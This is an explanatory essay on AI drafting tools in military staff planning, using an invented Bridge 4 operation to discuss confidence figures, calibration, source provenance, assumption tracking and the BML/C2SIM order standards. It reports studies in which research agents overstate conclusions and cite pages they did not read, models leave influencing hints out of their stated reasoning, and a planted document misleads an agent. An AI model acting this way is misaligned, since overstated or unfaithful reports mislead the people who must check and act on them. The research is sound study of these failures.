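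Intelligence agencies have not settled how much confidence to attach to a model's output, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article reports that CIA analysts are still experimenting with ways to validate and cite that output.

### Why "probably, with low confidence" makes sense

The two terms don't contradict or repeat each other, because they answer different questions. "Probably" gives the analyst's best estimate of whether the enemy will withdraw, while "low confidence" means that the estimate rests on little evidence.

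Suppose the intelligence officer puts the chance of withdrawal at 65 per cent because one patrol heard engines. A drone will look at the position at midnight, and the officer thinks it is equally likely to see loaded trucks, which would raise the estimate to 95 per cent, or fresh trenches, which would lower it to 35. The average is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 35 = 65, so 65 per cent is the right figure for now, although it will move by 30 points within hours. If the officer already had several good reports, the drone might move the estimate only to 70 or 60. The average would still be 65, but the officer could state that figure with much more confidence.

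The National Intelligence University gives "almost certainly" with low confidence as an example of a nonsensical pairing, and the same arithmetic shows why. If the estimate is 97 per cent and the drone's two possible findings are equally likely, one finding can raise the estimate to at most 100, so the other can lower it to no less than 94. A larger fall is possible only if the finding that would cause it is improbable. An estimate so close to certainty therefore cannot rest on evidence weak enough to be easily overturned.

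If confidence in a 65 per cent estimate is low and the plan allows the time, the commander has a reason to wait for the drone or send another patrol. If confidence is high, more reconnaissance will probably change little, and the battalion has to prepare for both possibilities.

Under Directive 203, an analyst may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Senior readers had complained that sentences combining the two confused them. S4 would have to be split into two sentences: "The enemy will probably withdraw. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one patrol that heard engines." The annotation should likewise have separate fields for likelihood and confidence, because an order format with a single certainty field could not record both. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried a similar scheme in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgement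 and letters for confidence in the source material, but later dropped it.

### Where a model's confidence figure comes from

Suppose the drafting tool prints "90%" beside S1. This could be the probability that the patrol sent the report, that the company was at the bridge at 1800, or that it is still there. The staff can check only the first against the message log. Beside S6, which is an instruction, "90%" could mean that the model copied the task correctly or that the battalion will succeed. Before using the number, the staff has to define the event it refers to and then find out how the tool produced the number.

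The simplest way to get a confidence level for a statement is to ask the model for one. The model writes "90%" the same way it writes the rest of the draft, by continuing the text with something that fits. The figure may reflect what the model has learned about its own errors, or it may only be the number that usually follows a firmly worded sentence. Words such as "probably" and "clearly" raise the same doubt, even when nobody asked for a figure.

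Software can also read the probabilities the model uses to choose its text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "60" had a probability of 0.9 after "Bridge 4 carries", the tool could print 90 per cent. But this is the probability of the wording, and the same meaning can be worded in several ways. The model might have given 0.5 to "withdraw", 0.2 to "retreat" and 0.15 to "pull back", which puts 0.85 on one meaning but only 0.5 on the word in the draft. Long claims also score lower because the probabilities multiply, so ten tokens at 0.95 each come to about 0.6. The tool's designers have to correct for both effects, and some commercial services do not release the probabilities.

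A tool can instead write the paragraph many times and count how often the drafts agree. If 18 of 20 drafts have the enemy withdrawing, the figure is 90 per cent. This avoids the wording problem, provided that the software can tell when two sentences mean the same thing, but it requires 20 drafts instead of one. It can detect claims that the model is guessing at, since guesses tend to vary, but not errors in the documents. If the engineer record gives the wrong limit for Bridge 4, all 20 drafts will repeat it, and the tool will report 100 per cent.

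The remaining option is a separate estimator, a program trained on claims that people have marked true or false. It learns which features of the claim and its sources, or of the drafting model's internal state, go with errors. It is the only one of these methods designed to learn from actual outcomes. But it needs a large set of checked claims, which a staff is most likely to have from exercises. An estimator trained on exercise orders could do badly in a real operation, where the sources are different and an enemy is trying to deceive the staff.

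### Checking the figure against outcomes

Confidence figures, however they are produced, are calibrated if claims marked 90 per cent prove true about 90 per cent of the time. A staff can test this on old drafts. If it checks by hand 50 claims that the tool marked 90 per cent and finds 38 true, the observed rate is 76 per cent, 14 percentage points below the stated one. A reviewer who trusted the label would have expected 5 errors, but there were 12.

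Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each claim had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, 38 or fewer would prove true in only about 1 set in 300. The sample is too small to establish the real rate precisely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 86 per cent. It also matters whether the errors are independent, because if eight of the 12 come from one wrong map, the result is mainly evidence about the map.

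Relabelling every such claim as 76 per cent would correct the average but might hide a larger problem, which is that some kinds of claim are much less reliable than others. Suppose 30 of the 50 were reference facts, of which 29 were true, and 20 were judgements, of which 9 were true. The facts would then be right 97 per cent of the time and the judgements 45 per cent. A staff should therefore test each kind of claim separately. Judgements take longer to test because the staff has to wait for the outcome.

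Good calibration alone does not reduce the work of checking. A tool that put 76 per cent beside every claim would be perfectly calibrated on these 50, but it would not show the reviewer where to start. The figure saves work only if wrong claims tend to get lower numbers than right ones. A staff can measure this by finding what share of a draft's errors fall in the lowest-rated fifth of its claims.

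### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A draft can also express too much confidence without giving any figure. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined this in research reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, has support for at least part of that conclusion, and is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. The study tests the strength of the wording, not stated probabilities, so it does not measure calibration.

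In their method, a language model first extracts a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches all the documents the report cites for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. Software groups the evidence from both agents by topic. Finally, a model scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat 3 and above as material smoothing and 4 and above as severe.

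Seven systems were tested on four sets of research questions. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 did best but still materially smoothed 23 to 32 per cent of their conclusions, depending on the set. Claude Opus 5.5 materially smoothed 45 to 54 per cent, and Gemini Deep Research 85 to 93 per cent. Severe smoothing affected 1 to 4 per cent of the two GPT models' conclusions and 22 to 35 per cent of Gemini's.

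Some of these claims would pass a citation check. An agent may combine individually sound findings into a result nobody has tested, extend a finding beyond the conditions in which it held, or present an open question as settled. In the Bridge 4 estimate, one message might report engines and another a shortage of fuel, and the model might write "The enemy is abandoning the bridge." Both links would lead to relevant messages, but the argument would leave out a third message about newly laid mines.

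Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question required the agent to choose between alternatives, because the agent dropped qualifications to justify its choice. Intelligence estimates may carry the same risk, since they have to rank the enemy's options.

The automatic scores are approximate. Two people scored 73 of the claims and gave the same score 58 per cent of the time. The model's scores matched one person's in 56 per cent of cases and were within one point in 93 per cent. But of the claims the model had flagged, that person scored only 62 per cent at 3 or above, so the rates for material smoothing may be too high. The comparison between systems is probably more reliable than the absolute figures. The questions were also about research, which is different material from a brigade's message log.

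Agents often cited pages they had not read. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on the extracts the search tool displayed, which may leave out a document's caveats. The researchers then had both models rewrite their reports on 61 questions, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both.

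| What the model had | Materially smoothed, Luna | Materially smoothed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

A headquarters that works from its own files can supply both if it keeps the selection of documents small enough for the model to read in full. Even under the best conditions, a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions were still too strong. The search for contrary evidence may be more useful to a reviewer. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the collected evidence and let them revise, the reports improved at least as much as they did with the complete documents, although the evidence was only a fifth to a tenth as long. A section chief with ten minutes for S4 could read a page of contrary messages but not the whole log.

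### Several reports with one origin

Sometimes every report agrees because they all repeat one person, and contrary evidence will not help in that case. Suppose a villager tells a patrol that an enemy company is at Bridge 4. The patrol reports it, the division includes it in its evening summary, and an allied liaison officer hears it from the division and passes it on. The brigade then has three documents from three organisations, and an officer might raise the report's grade to 1, "confirmed by other sources".

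Treating copies of one report as independent can cause a large error. If the chance of a company at the bridge was 50 per cent beforehand, and a report of it is four times as likely if the company is there as if it is not, one report raises the chance to 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the chance to 98 per cent, but three copies of one report leave it at 80. A staff that counted the copies as independent would write "almost certain" on ODNI's scale when it had grounds only for "likely".

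A record of origin can expose this if everyone who passed the report on kept the number of the message it came from. All three chains then end at the patrol's message, and software can count origins instead of documents. This is why Directive 206's rule about citing the most original source is useful in practice. According to Pangea Research, ODNI's standard also requires analysts who use open-source and commercial data to say who created the data, where it is hosted and what a reseller changed.

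The record can show that two reports share an origin, but it cannot prove that they are independent. If the liaison officer wrote only "local sources", no one can trace the report further. Two patrols may also have spoken to the villager and recorded him under different names. Software should therefore label such reports "no shared origin found" and let an officer decide whether to call them independent. A drafting model can make the problem worse by merging the three documents into "multiple sources report", which sounds like corroboration and leaves out where each document got its information.

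### A reliable channel carrying a planted report

An enemy who wants to mislead the brigade will try to use a channel the brigade trusts. Suppose the brigade's intercept team has been right for weeks and hears an order for the enemy company at Bridge 4 to withdraw by midnight. The team reports the words accurately and deserves its A for reliability. But the enemy commander knows that someone is listening and sent the order to be overheard. He also has trucks drive up and down behind the position so that the patrol hears engines.

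The reports reach the brigade through two channels that have no document in common, and they support each other. Counting their origins would give two, although one man arranged both. The credibility number does not reveal the deception either, because a planted report will usually fit what the staff already expects. ODNI's Directive 203 lists possible deception, motivation and access among the factors that affect a source's quality. In this case, those factors apply more to the enemy who sent the order than to the team that heard it, and a single letter for the channel does not distinguish between the enemy and the team.

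Language models seem to be poor at resisting this. Singha Roy and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhu and others showing that one misleading document can lead a research agent to a false conclusion in its final report.

A record of origin can show where information entered the chain and whether anyone altered it afterwards. If somebody slipped a forged message into the brigade's own files, the record might show an unknown author or a missing entry in the sending unit's log. The intercept's earliest entry is an enemy transmission, so a reviewer should ask whether the enemy could have known that the brigade was listening. An unbroken chain from the transmitter to S4 proves that the brigade received what the enemy sent, but it cannot show whether the enemy was lying.

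The record becomes more useful once the staff learns of the deception. If a prisoner reveals at 0200 that the withdrawal order was a ruse, an officer can search for the intercept's number and find S4 and any other claim that cites it. The search will miss a task that relies on the enemy's withdrawal but doesn't cite the intercept, unless someone has recorded that the task depends on S4.

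## Recording assumptions and what depends on them

1st Battalion reaches Bridge 4 at 0500, which is also its deadline for seizing the bridge, so S6 works only if the enemy company has already withdrawn. According to S4, the enemy will only "probably" withdraw, so the order depends on an unstated assumption that the company will be gone by 0500.

### What doctrine asks of an assumption

US joint doctrine, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, lets planners who lack facts treat a supposition as true only if it is "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue." Army planning manuals apply much the same tests, called validity and necessity. An assumption is valid if it is likely to be true, and necessary if the staff cannot continue planning without it.

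"The enemy will not shell the approach road" probably fails the first test, plausibility, because it assumes away something a competent enemy would do. "The river will still be there" fails the second, necessity, because the staff can plan without stating it. S5, that the bridge will be intact at 0500, is necessary if the brigade has no other way across. Its plausibility is doubtful, because a withdrawing enemy has good reason to destroy the bridge. If an assumption is necessary but not plausible, the staff has to change the plan.

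Under Army doctrine, even after an assumption passes the tests, the staff should keep trying to replace it with a fact, usually by turning it into a question for reconnaissance. The staff should also prepare a branch, or alternative plan, in case an important assumption proves false. The manuals warn that each additional assumption makes the plan more likely to be invalid, and that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong.

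The staff can record assumptions properly only if they can tell them from facts. The Army's 2022 planning manual, as the Center for Army Lessons Learned summarises it, lists the two separately in a running estimate. Small Wars Journal advises planners to write facts in the present tense, which helps with S5 because "will be intact" is about the future. But an assumption can also concern the present. "The enemy has no tanks east of the river" reads like a fact, although it may mean only that nobody has seen any. Software that sorted statements by tense would list it as a fact.

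At Fort Polk, an AI tool extracted the factors for mission analysis from the documents and put them into a structured draft. The captains write for the Modern War Institute that assumptions "still required human judgment", but they do not describe how the staff recorded or tracked them.

### A record that someone can act on

A bare list of assumptions gives a reviewer little idea of what to do. The record below adds to S5 the details a staff would need to confirm it or to respond if it failed. The times and units are invented. In this example, the brigade's tanks must start crossing the river at 0600, and an engineer company with a floating bridge needs four hours to drive to a site farther north and build the bridge.

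| Field | Entry for S5 |
|---|---|
| Statement | Bridge 4 will be standing at 0500 and able to carry the brigade's tanks. |
| Why the plan needs it | The scheme has only one crossing, and the tanks must start crossing at 0600. |
| Who confirms it, and by when | The brigade engineer, from drone and patrol reports, by 0145 |
| What would refute it | A missing or sagging span, or a pier too badly damaged for tanks |
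| What depends on it | The use of the load limit in S2, the 0325 departure in S3, and task S6 |

The statement is longer than the original because "intact" could mean several things. A bridge with a hole in the deck might still take infantry on foot. A drone operator and an engineer looking at the same picture could disagree about whether the bridge was intact, but they would be less likely to disagree about whether it could carry tanks.

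The deadline for checking an assumption depends on how long the alternative takes to prepare, so whoever sets it has to know what the staff would do if the assumption proved false. If the alternative is a floating bridge that has to be ready at 0600 and takes four hours, the engineers must leave by 0200, and a deadline of 0145 gives the commander fifteen minutes to decide. A model filling in this field might write "before the attack", which could mean 0320, too late to have the bridge ready in time.

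Nobody can confirm at 0145 that the bridge will still be standing at 0500. A drone can show that it is standing at 0130 and that no one is working underneath it. This makes S5 more likely, but the bridge could still fail in the remaining three and a half hours. The record should therefore keep S5 marked as an assumption, with the time of the latest observation, until the battalion reaches the bridge.

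### When the bridge is destroyed

If a pilot reports at 0130 that Bridge 4 has fallen into the river, the staff can use the last field of the record to go through the draft.

| Statement | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| S1, the enemy company reported at 1800 | Untouched. The patrol still sent the report, and the link still leads to it. |
| S2, the 60-tonne limit | The engineer record still gives the figure, but it no longer describes a usable bridge. |
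| S3, the march | The distance, speed and 95 minutes stand. The 0325 departure has lost its purpose. |
| S4, the enemy's withdrawal | It does not rest on S5, but the intelligence officer should look at it again. |
| S5, the bridge intact | Refuted, if the pilot is right. |
| S6, the seizure of the bridge | The battalion cannot seize a working crossing, so the commander must cancel or replace the task. |

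The staff saves time because it doesn't have to recheck S1 or most of S3. If an order has 300 claims and all their dependencies are recorded, the staff might need to recheck only 15 and could spend the remaining time on the new crossing.

The links record which statements lose their support when S5 fails, but they don't show whether the pilot's report is also new evidence about S4. If the enemy blew the bridge himself, he may have already left or decided to hold the far bank. An officer has to notice this, because no one could have listed in advance everything the loss of the bridge might suggest.

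Missing links are more dangerous. The logistics annex might send fuel trucks along "Route Blue", which crosses Bridge 4, and the officer who wrote that annex may never have seen the record for S5. The trace would return only S2, S3 and S6, and a tired reader could take these as the complete list. A text search for "Bridge 4" is a quick second check, but it would not find Route Blue either, so the staff would have to check the route on the map.

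### Truth maintenance

*An Assumption-based TMS* (Johan de Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system (TMS), a program that tracks which conclusions hold under which assumptions. A separate problem solver reasons about the subject matter and passes each conclusion to the TMS with a justification, which lists the statements the conclusion follows from.

De Kleer called a set of assumptions an environment. The program stores a label for every statement, which lists the smallest environments from which the statement follows. If an environment leads to a contradiction, the program records it as a "nogood" and removes any environment that contains it from every label.

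For the Bridge 4 plan, three assumptions are enough to show how this works:

- A: Bridge 4 stands at 0500.
- B: The enemy company has gone when 1st Battalion arrives.
- C: The engineers can have the floating bridge ready at 0600.

Because S6 is an instruction, the program tracks the statement "S6 can be carried out" instead. That statement depends on both A and B, so its label is {{A, B}}. The statement "the brigade can cross at 0600" holds if A and B are true, or if C is, so its label is {{A, B}, {C}}. The patrol's report depends on no assumptions, so its label contains only the empty environment, {{}}, and it holds whatever the staff assumes.

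When the staff accepts the pilot's report, {A} becomes a nogood. The program deletes {A, B} from both labels. The label for S6 is now empty, so the task has lost its support, but {C} still supports the crossing. The label for S1 does not change because it does not contain A.

Earlier systems, such as Jon Doyle's of 1979, kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had to revise it whenever an assumption changed. De Kleer's system keeps several alternatives at once, which would be useful if the pilot might have been looking at Bridge 14. The staff can enter "the pilot is right" as another assumption, D, and record that A and D cannot both be true. The original plan stays available under A and B, and the floating bridge option under C. The staff can compare the two while somebody checks the report, and they don't have to rebuild the order if the pilot corrects himself at 0150.

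The method can also expose assumptions that are each reasonable but cannot all be true. If the enemy is certain to blow the bridge when he leaves, {A, B} is a nogood, and S6 fails even though nobody has refuted A or B.

In practice the staff would have only probabilities, which de Kleer's original system does not handle. Suppose the enemy has a 65 per cent chance of leaving, as in the earlier example. If he leaves, the bridge has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and if he stays, 90 per cent. The overall chance that the bridge stands is then 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.9, or about 58 per cent. A and B are each more likely than not, so an officer who tested them separately might judge both plausible. But the chance that both hold is 0.65 × 0.4, or 26 per cent, so the plan would fail about three times in four.

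A truth maintenance system depends on the accuracy of its justifications. In de Kleer's design, the problem solver supplies each justification as it draws the conclusion, so the links reflect how the program reached that conclusion. When a language model writes an order and then fills in a "depends on" field, no such mechanism links the field to how the model produced the order.

### Assumption-based planning

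De Kleer's program starts from assumptions that someone has given it. A method from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, starts from a finished plan and looks for the assumptions underneath. James Dewar and colleagues described it for the US Army in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). The method has five steps:

1. Find the important assumptions, which are those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
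2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break during the life of the plan.
3. Define signposts, events or thresholds that show an assumption is becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for its failure.

For S5, a signpost could be enemy engineers climbing under the bridge deck. Unlike the refuting observation in the record, it would come while the bridge is still standing, giving the brigade time to react. A shaping action could be using machine-gun fire to keep the engineers away from the piers. Sending the floating bridge forward at 0200 would be a hedging action.

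Unlike a doctrinal branch, which can remain on paper until someone needs it, a hedging action uses the brigade's resources immediately, even if the assumption holds. The engineers driving north at 0200 cannot also clear mines on the battalion's road. A staff can therefore hedge against only a few assumptions, and the first two steps help it choose which ones.

Dewar's method was meant for long-range planning, in which an institution has years to watch for signposts, but a brigade has only hours. A signpost is useful to the brigade only if somebody can see the event and report it before 0145. Many signposts that a model might suggest, such as "a change in enemy intent", would not meet that condition.

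### The assumption missing from the list

A model asked for the assumptions behind the Bridge 4 order might list that the weather will stay within seasonal norms, that radio communications will work, and that the division will provide the support it has promised. All three are plausible, and an officer could defend each as necessary, but they would fit almost any order. The list omits assumption B, that the enemy company will be gone when the battalion arrives. If B is false, the battalion cannot attack on time, even if the weather is clear and the radios work perfectly.

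Assumption B is easy to miss because S4 presents the withdrawal as a judgement, properly qualified with "probably", and a reader may think the order has therefore dealt with the uncertainty. But S6 drops the qualification. Each sentence is acceptable by itself, and the assumption lies in the step from S4 to S6.

A list of harmless assumptions may be worse than no list, because it suggests that someone has already asked what the plan takes for granted. The commander might ask this if the assumptions paragraph were empty.

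It also matters whether an assumption came from the officers or the model. At Fort Polk the officers devised the concept, and the model wrote it up from a transcript. The model could only infer the officers' assumptions from what they said, and it may have added its own when it filled gaps in the transcript, for example by choosing a march speed that suits dry roads. The officers can list their own assumptions, but to identify the model's they have to rely on its account of how it produced the text, or find some way to test that account.

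### Do models report what influenced them?

Experiments from 2025 give reason to doubt such accounts. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. One hint was a user's remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and another was the answer itself, included in data attached to the question. The researchers selected the cases in which the model changed its answer to match the hint, because the hint had very probably caused the change. They then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint.

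Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation was not more likely to be complete. Both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, found much lower rates of failure with questions that contained no planted hint. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and they looked for models that did this systematically and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.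 Unlike the earlier study, this one detects only influences strong enough to produce a contradiction, which a hidden assumption about a bridge would not usually do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied to the Anthropic result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR made the hints harder to use, so that the models had to work something out in writing before they could benefit from them. The written reasoning then nearly always showed the hint. This is encouraging for calculations such as the march time, which may need several written steps. It helps less with S5 or B, because a model can assume that a bridge will be standing without working anything out, and such an assumption can shape a draft without appearing in the reasoning.

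All three studies looked at reasoning written before the answer. A list of assumptions requested after the draft is finished is further removed from the process that produced the draft. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a small example of an explanation requested afterwards. It traces the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as schools teach it, rather than the computation it had used.

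The models in these experiments are now old, and the rates could be quite different for current ones. The tasks were also short questions with known answers, unlike an operation order. The method still applies to staff work. The researchers changed one input and checked how the output changed, rather than relying on the model's own explanation of the cause.

### Negating an assumption and redrafting

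A staff can similarly tell the model that Bridge 4 will be down at 0500, have it write the order again, and compare the two versions. If S6 disappears, the draft depended on the bridge, even if the model's list omits it.

One redraft is not enough, because a model's text varies from run to run. If S6 appears in 9 of 10 drafts written from the original documents but in only 1 of 10 written with the bridge down, that is good evidence that S6 depends on the bridge. If it appears in 9 of 10 both times, the task may not depend on the bridge, but the model may also have failed to account for the change, or other documents may have contradicted it. For example, a movement table that still routes the tanks over Bridge 4 could lead the model to keep them there.

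The test also measures what the model does, which may differ from what the operation requires. If the bridge has collapsed into the river and the draft still orders the battalion to seize it, the model has made an error, and the order still depends on the bridge standing. A person has to judge whether an order stayed the same because the model made an error or because the order doesn't depend on the assumption.

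The number of redrafts also limits the test. Redrafting ten times for each of twelve assumptions produces 120 orders, and testing the assumptions in pairs would add 66 combinations. A staff would have to save the test for the two or three assumptions it worries about most. The test also can't negate an assumption that nobody has thought of, so it would miss B if nobody had listed it.

Asking questions about the plan can widen the search a little. The brigade executive officer at Fort Polk had an AI tool write pointed questions about the plan and took them to the synchronisation meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A similar question about S6, such as what happens if the company is still there, would lead an officer to B in a few seconds. The Modern War Institute article calls generating such questions the most underappreciated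 use of the tools but does not report which problems they uncovered.

### Listing assumptions before seeing the model's list

An officer who reads the model's three harmless assumptions first will probably think of similar ones. To avoid this, the officer who devised the plan can write a list before reading the model's, ideally by asking what would have to be true for each task to work. The staff then compares the two lists and looks most closely at the assumptions that appear on only one.

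The overlap between the officer's list and the model's gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions both have missed. Suppose the officer lists 8 assumptions and the model lists 10, with 5 in common. The model has found 5 of the officer's 8. If it has found the same share of all the important assumptions, its 10 are 5/8 of the total, so the total is 16. The combined lists contain 13, so about three are still missing. Biologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

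The estimate is probably too low because it relies on the officer and the model missing things independently, when both have learned from the same doctrine and are reading the same reports. Both lists are likely to omit anything that everyone in the headquarters takes for granted, and the overlap between the lists can't reveal an assumption that both omit for a shared reason.

Military planners have begun to try this sort of comparison. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) draw lessons from planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in the 2024–25 academic year. In four of these exercises, a small number of students could use a language model. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the model's, and that planning teams set checkpoints where AI tests their assumptions. Their evidence comes from student surveys and the vendor's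 usage data, and they did not measure whether the comparisons found missing assumptions.

Two of Chapa and Cantu's observations bear on how well such checkpoints would work. Students used the tool more readily outside their own field. An artillery officer, for instance, was much keener on it when planning supply. The tool can fill real gaps for such an officer, but his own list of assumptions will be short, and he is the person least able to see what is missing from the model's. Students also tended to settle questions among themselves without the tool, so Chapa and Cantu want the checkpoints to be compulsory.

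### Comparing independent drafts

A staff can also have several models plan the same operation separately and compare what each assumed. The plans themselves may be more useful for this than their lists of assumptions. If one draft has the force cross at Bridge 4 and another has it build a floating bridge to the north, the difference points to S5 even if neither list includes it.

However, different models are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If drafts from three different models share an assumption, that is therefore only weak evidence that the assumption is safe,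 and agreement among three drafts from the same model is even weaker evidence.

Giving the models different documents makes their drafts more independent. Every model that reads the intercepted withdrawal order is likely to plan for the enemy to leave. If the staff withholds the intercept from one model, its draft may have the battalion start an hour earlier and fight for the bridge. An officer comparing the departure times would then have to ask why they differ.

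## How Battle Management Language and C2SIM represent an order

If Bridge 4 falls, the staff can use the record for S5 to find task S6. But in an ordinary order, S6 is only a sentence, and software cannot reliably tell which battalion, bridge and time it means. Battle Management Language (BML) is a family of restricted languages in which writers must state such details explicitly. Its developers designed it for communication between systems, not to help reviewers. They wanted command systems (the map and message software that headquarters use) to exchange orders and reports with simulations and robotic forces without a person retyping them.

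Suppose a staff in a training exercise writes an order for 1st Battalion. Without a common format, an operator has to read the order and enter the moves into the simulation, and someone else has to type the simulated battalion's progress back into the command system. Both steps take time and can introduce errors, such as typing 0530 instead of 0500. The problem is harder for coalitions, because their members also differ in language and doctrine.

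### From BML to C2SIM

Researchers proposed BML as a standard for the US Army in 2001. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) later published two standards. The Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL, SISO-STD-007-2008) describes the sides, their units and equipment, the weather and the map graphics at the start of a simulation. Coalition BML (C-BML, SISO-STD-011-2014) covers the orders and reports that follow. In the Bridge 4 example, an MSDL file would place 1st Battalion and the enemy company on the map, and a C-BML file would tell the battalion what to do.

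MSDL and C-BML did not fit together well. Pullen, Corner and colleagues explain in *Command and Control System to Simulation System Interoperation* that the two used different data models, so they did not describe the same things in the same way. C-BML standardised the components of a message but not complete messages, and it concentrated on land manoeuvre. In September 2014, SISO set up a group to replace both standards with one, C2SIM. SISO published C2SIM in 2020 as SISO-STD-019-2020, with a companion standard for land operations, SISO-STD-020-2020.

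NATO working groups tested the idea at each stage. MSG-048 ran from 2006 to 2009. In *Testing a NATO OPORD Schema with C-BML*, Pullen, Ababneh and colleagues report that a team from ten nations connected six national command systems to five national simulations for the group's final experiment. The group concluded that exchanging orders and reports in a standard digital form was workable and useful. MSG-085, which started in 2010, examined whether C-BML would be useful in operations and added MSDL for setting up the scenario. Both groups found that the operational requirements needed to be clearer.

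MSG-145 then planned three rounds of tests for the draft C2SIM standard in 2019. National teams would test their systems alone and in pairs in May, test C2SIM at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise, in June, and plan a mission together from different locations in July. At least some of these tests took place, since OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* provides server logs from the CWIX tests of 20 June 2019 and the orders from a later exercise.

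These trials show that systems from different countries can exchange an order and act on it in a simulation. Much of the evidence comes from people who built the standard, such as Mark Pullen, who co-chaired the SISO group. The published accounts do not compare encoded and written orders by how long officers took to check them or how many errors they found.

Development continued after 2020. OpenC2SIM lists a trial schema for CWIX 2023 and new versions of its server and editing software for CWIX 2024. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has written *C2SIM-SERVER*, a successor to the server that George Mason University built for the NATO trials. It is undated and still implements the 2020 standards. Neither project describes a headquarters issuing orders in C2SIM during a real operation, so the documented use is in experiments and exercises. It is unclear how widely C2SIM was used in 2025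 and 2026.

### An order as a verb with slots

In the mid-2000s, Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb worked out a grammar for BML. Each task starts with a verb, and a fixed sequence of slots follows it. In simplified form, the sequence is:

verb, tasker, taskee, affected, where, when, why, label

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. "Affected" is the unit or object the action is directed at. The verb determines which slots the task needs. For example, "advance" requires a route and "seize" requires something to seize. The label is a unique name that other statements can use to refer to the task. If T2 is to seize Bridge 4 and T3 is for the tanks to cross it, the "why" of T2 can be "to enable T3".

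The grammar removes much of the ambiguity. A writer of prose might use "take", "secure" and "seize" for the same action, although US doctrine gives "secure" and "seize" different meanings. In BML the writer has to choose one verb from a list. The writer can still choose the wrong verb, and a reviewer may be less likely to question a verb from an official list than a vague one in prose.

C-BML also divides each task into fields. Pullen, Ababneh and colleagues at George Mason University used it to build a digital NATO operation order, working with a development version that they offered to MSG-085 rather than a published standard. Each task in the order has fields for who performs it, what they do, when they start and where, plus optional fields for the end time, the affected unit or object and the reason. A start time can be a clock time or relative to another task, and a location can refer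 to one already defined in the order. If the march, the seizure and the crossing all refer to one entry for Bridge 4, the staff can correct its coordinates for all three tasks by changing that entry.

The researchers tested this order with a simulated reconnaissance unit that moved along a track and reported on mines, a bridge and the enemy. They sent the order to a server, and an interface passed instructions from the server to OneSAF, a US Army simulation that moved the unit and produced its reports. A simulated unit misidentifies what it observes only if someone programs it to, which may be one reason this work covers tasks in much more detail than the reliability of sources.

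The table shows which parts of the George Mason order had separate fields and which were free text.

| Part of the order | Separate fields | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Order number and type, issuing unit, time, references | None |
| Situation | Units, weather, the enemy's most probable and most dangerous courses of action | Assumptions, commander's evaluation |
| Mission | Tasks | Description of the mission |
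| Execution | Phases and tasks | Commander's intent, concept of operations |
| Administration and logistics | None | All of it |
| Command and signal | None | All of it |

Pullen and colleagues ask whether this is still too much free text. It probably is for tracing dependencies. The logistics paragraph would mention the fuel trucks on Route Blue, but no field there would connect them to Bridge 4, so a search of the encoded tasks would miss them too.

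### C2SIM's ontology and schema

C2SIM starts from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they are related. The SISO group first drew its data model in the Unified Modeling Language, a diagram notation for software engineers. In 2017 it switched to an ontology, which defines meanings more strictly and arranges them in a hierarchy.

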